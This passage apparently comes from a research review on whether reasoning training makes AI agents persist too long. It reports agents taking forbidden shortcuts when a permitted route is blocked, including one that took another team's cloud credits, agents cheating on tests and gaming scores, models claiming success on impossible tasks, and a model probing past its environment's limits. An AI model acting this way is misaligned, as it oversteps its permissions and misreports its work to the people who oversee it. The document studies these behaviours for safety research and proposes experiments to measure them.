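Reinforcement learning more clearly affects whether a model admits that a question has no answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) compared four models before and after this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable math problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets of questions, one of which was factual rather than mathematical.

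*AbstentionBench* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than comparable models without reasoning training. The paper suggests that rewards for clearly correct answers may have too much influence on how a model handles uncertain ones. This fits the earlier point that such rewards give a model nothing for conceding.

This effect isn't universal, since R1 and V3 declined almost equally often in the earlier test with irrelevant passages. Failing to concede also doesn't require much effort, because a model can invent an answer at once. Still, an agent with this habit might report success when it should report that the task can't be done.

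Reasoning can also make a model follow a rule more closely at the expense of accuracy. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), models had to recommend only peer-reviewed journal articles. Models without reasoning broke this restriction 66–75% of the time, mostly by naming real papers from conferences and preprint sites. Reasoning models still delivered a list and broke the restriction only 13–26% of the time, but they altered the details of real papers in 11–13% of cases and made papers up in another 11–12%.

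In the file-lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi found that agents allowed to reason broke fewer locks and completed the task more often, so they weren't following the rules simply by doing less. Reasoning before an action is different from having been trained to reason, but this result makes it hard to argue that longer thought generally makes agents break rules.

### Goals that would help with almost any task

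Some researchers worry that training models to achieve goals will lead them to seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or protection from being shut down. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In 2025, He, Li and colleagues built the InstrumentalEval benchmark to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such goals. Comparing saved versions of one model comes closer to isolating the effect of that training than comparing finished models from different developers.

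*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, on the benchmark's 76 tasks. Another language model scored each written response, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Version of OLMo-3-7B-Think | Instrumental responses |
|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25.0% |
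| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning, when the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning added six more instrumental responses by step 200 and then removed most of them. The peak is the least reliable point in the table, because a second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of responses there, compared with 88% for the final version.

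The evidence is stronger for the fall from the supervised version to the final one. Thirteen tasks changed from an instrumental response to an ordinary one, and three changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed a similar fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

However, Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. If the later versions reasoned longer, more of their responses may have ended before they reached a plan, which would lower the score even if what the model would do had not changed.

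Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested what appears to be the same pair of 32-billion-parameter OLMo models and found that gaming rose by 32%. Training seems to have made the model less likely to write about gaining power or avoiding shutdown but more likely to choose an improper route to a high score. These findings are compatible, since a reward for correct answers has little to do with shutdown but a lot to do with scoring. The answer also depends heavily on whether researchers score what a model writes about a scenario or what it does to complete a task.

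*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) found a small difference in the other direction. When prompts discouraged instrumental goals, the reasoning version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still expressed them in 9.9% of responses, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary version. At 30 billion parameters, the figures were 4.2% and 2.8%. Prompts that encouraged such goals raised the reasoning models' rates by about 70 percentage points, so the prompt had a much larger effect than the type of model.

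### Agents with a blocked route

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested what agents do when the permitted way to finish a task fails. They gave ten models seven command-line tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. When the rules forbade the shortcut but the official procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37 of 210. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference.

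These agents usually tried to comply before they broke a rule. The researchers confirmed 83 uses of the shortcut from the transcripts across all conditions, including some in which the rules allowed it. In 74 of these cases, the agent had tried the official procedure first. We would expect this sequence from over-persistence.

But most runs with a blocked procedure did not end that way. In one task, a cloud service was short of credits and the permitted measures could not cover the gap. GLM-5.1 took credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in any condition, while two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in the full count. The study did not compare matched versions of these models from before and after reasoning training, so the differences could equally come from how each developer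 trained its models to use tools or follow rules.

Agents also took fewer shortcuts when they had an approved way to report that the task was blocked. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, adding one reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. As with the data-entry task, some agents that seemed determined to finish would stop when stopping counted as acceptable.

#### Conflicting instructions

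An agent may also break a rule because it misjudges which instruction takes priority. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five models cheated in 88% of the relevant runs. After the researchers added one sentence clarifying the priority, none did. The agents' reasoning often mentioned the risk of failing the evaluation, so the goal did influence them, but if they had been driven to pass the test at any cost, they would have kept cheating after the clarification.

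In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave two other versions of GPT-5.6 office tasks with a completion target that they could not reach within the rules but could reach with a forbidden tool. The agents never used the tool in 840 runs, at either low or maximum reasoning effort. Clear rules may likewise explain this result, which agrees with GPT-5.6 Luna's zero violations in the NAVER study before the researchers added their persistence prompts.

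The result is less reassuring about long reasoning than it looks, because even at maximum effort the median run contained fewer than 500 reasoning tokens. Also, only 30 runs included a message, sent while the agent could still use the forbidden tool, telling it that the tool would count. The agent never used the tool in those runs, but zero uses in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5%.

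In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) argue that advanced reasoning makes violations worse because it helps models justify them. They created conflicts between a user's goal and a safety rule, such as a ban on flights when only a flight would arrive in time. GPT-4o satisfied 71% of safety constraints under low pressure but only 55% under high pressure. Asking it to reflect on its plan first did not help.

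Their evidence concerns general ability rather than reasoning training. GPT-4o, a chat model, scored highest for justifying violations in their basic comparison. GPT-4o also assigned those scores. A model can evidently justify breaking a rule without having been trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

### Persistence in a deployed long-horizon model

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model trained for long-running tasks often kept trying when it reached the limits of its environment, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. Sometimes the new model looked for ways past those limits. OpenAI paused internal access, added new tests, training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

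The general-disposition hypothesis predicts this behaviour, but when a model has been trained on both reasoning and long tool-using tasks, we can't tell from its persistence which kind of training caused it. Training on long tool-using tasks may be enough by itself to make an agent continue for too long.

Other changes could have contributed. A more capable model may find something else to try at a point where an earlier one would have stopped. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the new model to remember them better kept it within those instructions for longer. Some violations may therefore have come from forgetting a rule rather than from a stronger tendency to finish.

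## Measurements and experiments that could settle the question

Few of the studies so far recorded what an agent did right after a failure. Researchers have built tests that do, but mostly for finished models whose training differs in many ways at once.

### Why success rates can't show persistence

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the agent stops with probability q. Its chance of succeeding before it stops is

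P(success) = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the agent quits with probability q after each failure. If p is 20% and q is 10%, the agent eventually succeeds on 71.4% of tasks. Training could raise this to 81.1% by making the agent more competent, so that p rises to 30%, or more persistent, so that q falls to 5.8%. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show which of the two changed.

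*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) found a similar separation in real agents. The data come from Toolathlon, where 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Comparing runs within these pairs holds ability and difficulty fixed. Lee reports that after an error, agents called the failed tool again about 47% of the time, whether or not the run went on to succeed. Success rates don't measure this habit. The 47% figure is only a crude measure of it, because calling the same tool again can mean repeating a mistake or correcting it.

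### The chance of stopping after each failure

If n_k runs reach a k-th failure and d_k of them stop there, the chance of stopping at that point is h_k = d_k / n_k. The share of runs that would remain active after K failures, if stopping were the only way for a run to end, is

S(K) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_K)

A small difference in how often an agent stops after a failure matters a good deal in a long task. If an agent stops after 10% of its failures, 35% of its runs are still active after ten failures (0.9^10). If it stops after 7%, 48% are still active.

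The number of times an agent quits should be divided by the number of failures it meets, because a more capable agent fails less often and so has fewer occasions to quit. Suppose two agents each quit after 10% of failures, and each starts with 100 runs that have failed once. Each agent quits 10 runs and tries again in the other 90. If the weaker agent then succeeds in 30 and fails in 60, it quits 6 more, for a total of 16. If the stronger agent succeeds in 60 and fails in 30, it quits only 3 more, for a total of 13. The stronger agent abandons fewer runs even though it is just as likely to quit after a failure.

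Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as stopping. An agent stops when it ends the episode or hands the task back. Running out of steps doesn't count, and neither does writing a command that the scaffold can't read, as R1 sometimes did. Successful runs drop out as they finish, so the remaining runs are increasingly on hard tasks. It's therefore safest to compare agents on the same tasks.

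Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this kind of survival analysis to 84,540 runs by eight models. In each of up to 20 steps, the agent could claim a small reward and end the episode, or wait for a reward twice as large. About one run in six ended early. The researchers estimated survival curves and fitted the model

log(h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))) = α_t + X_i β

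where h_i(t) is the chance that agent i ends the episode at step t, given that it has not done so already. The term α_t lets this chance vary over time, X_i describes the experimental conditions, and β measures their effects. To study persistence, researchers could count failures instead of steps and include the type of training in X_i. A fall in the stopping chance from 10% to 7% would then appear as a coefficient of about −0.39.

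In this task, the agent's explanations for stopping followed the role assigned in the prompt, so they are weak evidence of what caused it to stop, and researchers shouldn't rely on them. When the prompt cast the agent as a child, 53.8% of its explanations for claiming early cited impulse or craving. When the prompt cast it as an older person, 63.8% cited costs and benefits. The task doesn't measure persistence after failure, because nothing goes wrong while the agent waits.

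### Retries, repeated actions and changes of approach

*ScrambleToolBench* records several ways an agent can respond to a failure. It gives each agent 28 tools with meaningless names and five tasks in a row, with up to 100 steps per task. One condition has random timeouts, and another changes the function of a quarter of the tool names between tasks. An outdated call uses a name for its old function.

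| Model | Retried at once after a timeout | Retried at some point | Failures caused by quitting | Outdated calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.8% | 78.7% | 2.5% | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 58.6% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9% | 59.4% | 37.5% | 2.75 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.3% | 43.3% | 46.9% | 3.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 18.7% | 0% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 21.4% | 100% | 0.20 |

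These measures don't reduce to a single score. GPT-5.4 immediately retried almost half of its timed-out calls, but it quit in every episode it failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash seldom retried a call and never quit. It still completed 85% of the episodes with random timeouts, so its low retry rate did little harm.

Outdated calls are a sign of perseveration, but their number also depends on how long an agent keeps working. GPT-OSS 20B made very few, probably because it quit before it had many chances. A fairer measure would be the number of repeated actions divided by the number of failures after which the agent continued.

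#### Whether a change of approach uses the evidence

*ScrambleToolBench* can also show whether an agent changes its approach sensibly. When the names change, seven tools exchange names in a ring. Suppose an agent calls the name it has been using to read files and gets a network test instead. It can then call the network test's old name, and by repeating this step, find the file reader in at most six extra calls.

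An agent that follows this method and already knows every tool needs an average of 4.25 extra calls per task. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 5.6 times as many and Claude Sonnet 5 needed 7.5 times as many. Claude took the next step in the chain in 14.1% of its opportunities, compared with 10.6% for a random choice among the names it knew. Gemini did so in 11.0%, almost exactly the random rate. Both agents abandoned a name that no longer worked, but they made little use of the information from the failure.

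More reasoning during the test affected the two models differently. At low effort, Gemini failed 18 of 20 episodes with changing names and quit in all 18. At high effort, it failed two. It may have become less inclined to quit, or it may have had fewer occasions to quit because it succeeded more often. Claude never quit at any effort level. At high effort, it made about 20% fewer calls to tools it had already explored, so its search became less repetitive but not more persistent.

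#### Staying with tools that no longer work

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. Over 90 turns, an agent handles scheduling requests with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which works reliably at a time. The reliable group changes without notice, and the tools' descriptions stay the same. To separate perseveration (sticking with the old group after the change) from ordinary mistakes, some runs branch into a control in which the reliable group doesn't change.

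In one comparison, a group that had never worked before became the reliable one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite left that group out in 57% of turns, compared with 19% in the control. GPT-5.5 left it out in 13%, compared with 2%. Ye also measured how often an agent used exactly the same combination of groups throughout the period after a shift. GPT-5.5 did this in only 9% of periods, much less often than the other three models.

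A success rate can also hide an agent's continued use of old tools. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns after the shift to the new group of tools, but only a quarter of its calls went to that group.

Instructing GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to reuse whatever had last worked, and to switch after a failure, reduced the rate at which they left out the newly reliable group to zero. MiMo-V2.5's rate rose from 34% to 44% with the same instruction, though each model had only eight runs with it. Some models can evidently change their approach when told to, even if they don't by default. A training experiment should therefore test agents both with and without such an instruction.

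#### Staying with a goal for too long

An agent can also persist with a goal after a better one becomes available. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a fishing game from earlier research on people. In each of 300 rounds, the player chooses one of three kinds of sea animal, and each full net earns a point. Switching to another kind empties the net, but the offers change so much that switching is often worth the loss.

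The researchers calculated how valuable abandoning the current goal had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player would score 0, and a higher score means staying too long. The average score was 3.17 for people, 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.67 for Qwen3 32B and 4.55 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, so the researchers could not calculate a score for it.

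The human persistence score is useful for comparison but a poor target, because people also stay with a goal too long. A similar score also doesn't imply equal skill. Qwen was about as persistent as people but filled 34.1 nets to their 38.6, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. The game has no failed actions, so it measures commitment to a goal and not recovery from an error.

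### Checks before finishing and stopping on impossible tasks

A simple measure of self-verification is the share of episodes in which the agent tests its result after its last change. Mehta and colleagues recorded something close to this when they counted how often their model ran a formal test. But an agent may run a test that would pass even if the result were wrong. Researchers could therefore plant a fault that produces no error message, such as a save command that reports success but saves nothing, and count how often the agent finds it before declaring the task complete.

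Researchers could measure appropriate stopping by pairing each solvable task with a nearly identical impossible one. For example, the only copy of a required file could be in an unusual folder in one version and not exist in the other. The impossible version shouldn't depend on a rule against finishing, because an agent might then stop just to obey the rule.

A standard formula from signal detection theory separates an agent's ability to tell the two versions apart from its general willingness to stop:

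d′ = z(stops on impossible tasks) − z(stops on solvable tasks)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Suppose an agent stops on 70% of impossible tasks and 30% of solvable ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.05. After training, it stops on only 15% of solvable tasks. If it has merely become less willing to stop, d′ stays the same and it stops on about 50% of impossible tasks. If it now stops on 85% of them, d′ has risen to about 2.07, and the agent has become better at recognising when to stop. A test with only solvable tasks would miss the difference.

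### An experiment with four arms

The decisive experiment would train copies of one base model in four ways, one for each combination of short or long token horizon and short or long interaction horizon. All four groups could train on repairing small programs, with a reward only for a correct repair. The limits below are illustrative.

| | Short interaction: one response | Long interaction: up to 50 tool calls |
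|---|---|---|
| Short token horizon: 1,000 tokens per response | brief reasoning, then a complete repair | brief reasoning before each command |
| Long token horizon: 16,000 tokens per response | long reasoning, then a complete repair | long reasoning before each command |

In the single-response arms, the prompt would include every file the model needs. In the long-interaction arms, the model would have to find the files, edit them and run tests. Comparing the two single-response arms would show whether long reasoning alone affects how an agent responds to failure. Comparing the two short-token arms would show the effect of long interaction without long reasoning.

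A task that allows 50 calls may need only a few. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions that could complete it. By that definition, a two-step task is still short even if an agent fails at it fifty times. Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthen tasks by inserting steps that the agent can't skip, or by combining several tasks into one. The same methods would ensure that agents in the long-interaction arms train on tasks that require many actions.

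Longer episodes contain more text, so if every arm trains on the same number of tasks, the long arms train on more text, which was a problem in Dang's comparison. If every arm gets the same amount of text, the long arms see fewer tasks. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the choice matters.

#### Tool training and new environments

Every arm would also receive the same brief training in how to format tool calls. Unlike Yu's examples, the training examples should contain no failed commands or changes of strategy, because those would teach the behaviour that the experiment is meant to detect. The base model's training data matters for the same reason. Kimi-Dev had already been trained to backtrack with simulated tools, so a model with a well-documented training history would be a better choice. A fifth copy with only the tool-format training would show how persistent the model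 was before reinforcement learning.

The tests should use environments that no arm of the experiment was trained in, such as booking systems and file stores. They also need to be easy enough for the model to make progress. The main version of *ScrambleToolBench* would be too hard for a small model, because GPT-OSS 20B solved no tasks once the tool names were scrambled.

#### Matching the chance of success

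An agent that is more likely to succeed has more reason to continue. The simplest way to remove this difference between arms is to make the environment alone determine the chance of success. For instance, a server could accept each connection attempt with a probability of 20%, regardless of the agent's skill.

This works for retries but not for tasks where the agent has to find a better approach. For those tasks, researchers could save the environment just after a failure and restart each agent from that point many times, without the option to stop. The share of restarts that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success if it continues. They could then compare how often agents in each arm stop when their estimated chances are similar. Lee proposes a related method, in which copies of a run continue from the same point with and without an intervention.

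#### Long reasoning without backtracking

Even a clear difference between the two single-response arms could have a cause other than backtracking, such as the model learning to work with long texts. A control arm should therefore train on equally long chains of thought that contain no backtracking. This control is especially important because Yandex found that selecting traces by length worked almost as well as selecting for backtracking.

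A control for length could use problems that are long but have no dead ends, such as carrying out hundreds of steps of a known procedure, though this changes the subject matter. Another could edit the traces to replace each abandoned approach with a more detailed version of the correct working, though this requires supervised training. Each control can be compared with a backtracking arm trained in the same way. If stopping falls by a similar amount in both, that would point to length or practice, whereas a fall only in the backtracking arm would point to backtracking itself.

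#### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares the long-token, single-response arm with the short-token one.

| Measurement | General disposition | Format-bound | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping after a failed command, with equal chances of success | less often | little or no change | no change |
| The same, with reasoning switched off | still less often | no change | no change |
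| Changes of approach | more attempts, not necessarily better ones | more in thought than in commands | better chosen |
| Checks before finishing | more often while the goal seems unmet | mostly in the chain of thought | better at finding faults |
| Stops on impossible tasks | less often | little change | as often or more often |
| Success on ordinary tasks | may rise | changes little | rises |

The first row is the most important because only the general-disposition hypothesis predicts a clear change there. The stops on impossible tasks then show whether the disposition is harmful. Long reasoning might also change nothing by itself but make long-interaction training more effective, in which case only the two long-interaction arms would differ from each other. That would fit Liu and Guan's finding that written thinking helped agents retain their abilities outside the training environment.

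#### How many failures the experiment needs

Suppose the short-token arm stops after 10% of failures and the long-token arm after 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350 failures

This assumes that failures are independent, but failures in the same run are usually correlated. Lee found that a call outside the usual set of tools for a task made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. If each run contains m failures with correlation ρ, the required number of failures is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five failures per run and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, so each arm needs about 1,890 failures, or 380 runs.

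Testing whether long reasoning has a different effect in the long-interaction arms requires more data. Detecting a three-point difference between the two effects, with similar stopping rates, would take about 2,700 independent failures in each of the four arms.

Each arm needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two models trained the same way may differ by chance. A comparison of one model per arm could establish only that those two models differ, however many failures it included. These runs are probably the most expensive part of the experiment.

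Kimi-Dev, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Dang's study did not vary the two horizons independently. Other researchers may have, particularly at AI companies, which don't publish all their training comparisons.

### Steering the model's backtracking

A second kind of experiment would intervene inside a trained model. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in these activations that affects a particular behaviour. Adding that direction to the activations while the model writes is called steering. Venhoff and colleagues showed in 2025 that steering could control backtracking in reasoning models.

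Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied where such a direction comes from. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by R1. GPT-4o marked the places where the model backtracked in 300 chains of thought. The researchers then calculated

v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

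The best results came from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. Adding v made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. The researchers used the frequency of these words as a measure of backtracking after comparing it with human and model judgements.

The researchers then calculated the direction from the original Llama model's activations on the same text. This version worked about as well on the reasoning model, but neither version made the original model backtrack. They conclude that reasoning training repurposed a representation the original model already had. Because the direction did not simply make the word "wait" more likely, they suggest it may represent a more abstract concept.

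If that concept is something like "this approach isn't working", a failed command might also activate it, as the general-disposition hypothesis requires. If it is specific to written derivations, the format-bound hypothesis is more plausible. Checking whether the direction is active when an agent reads an error message would not be enough to decide between them, because Ward and colleagues found it throughout ordinary reasoning, even where no backtracking followed. They also think it is only one of several signals involved.

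Steering would be a better test. Researchers could save an agent's state just after a failed command, add the direction while the agent reads the error and writes its next turn, and count how often it stops, repeats the command or changes its approach. If steering makes the agent write "wait" more often in its reasoning but doesn't change its commands, the habit is confined to the chain of thought. If steering changes the commands even with reasoning switched off, reasoning and action share at least part of a mechanism. That still wouldn't show that training on mathematics had made the agent more persistent, since a shared mechanism might go unused in ordinary runs.

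Researchers running this test should include random directions of the same size as a control, because Ward and colleagues found that random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. They should steer after successful commands too, to see whether the agent starts to redo work that needs no correction. They should also use a range of strengths, since an effect might need stronger steering in an agent than in plain text, or might have a lower maximum. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents: One Gain Ratio Does Not Identify Potency and Efficacy* (2026) refers to this distinction in its subtitle.

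The four-arm experiment would allow a stronger version of this test. If long reasoning had reduced a model's chance of stopping from 10% to 7%, researchers could find the backtracking direction in that model and remove it during agent runs. If the chance then rose back towards 10% without a general loss of ability, that would suggest that the agent's persistence depends on the same mechanism as its backtracking in thought.

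Ward and colleagues measured backtracking only in text and in a single model. There doesn't yet seem to be a published test of whether steering backtracking changes an agent's retries, but research on steering agents is recent, so such a test could easily have been missed.
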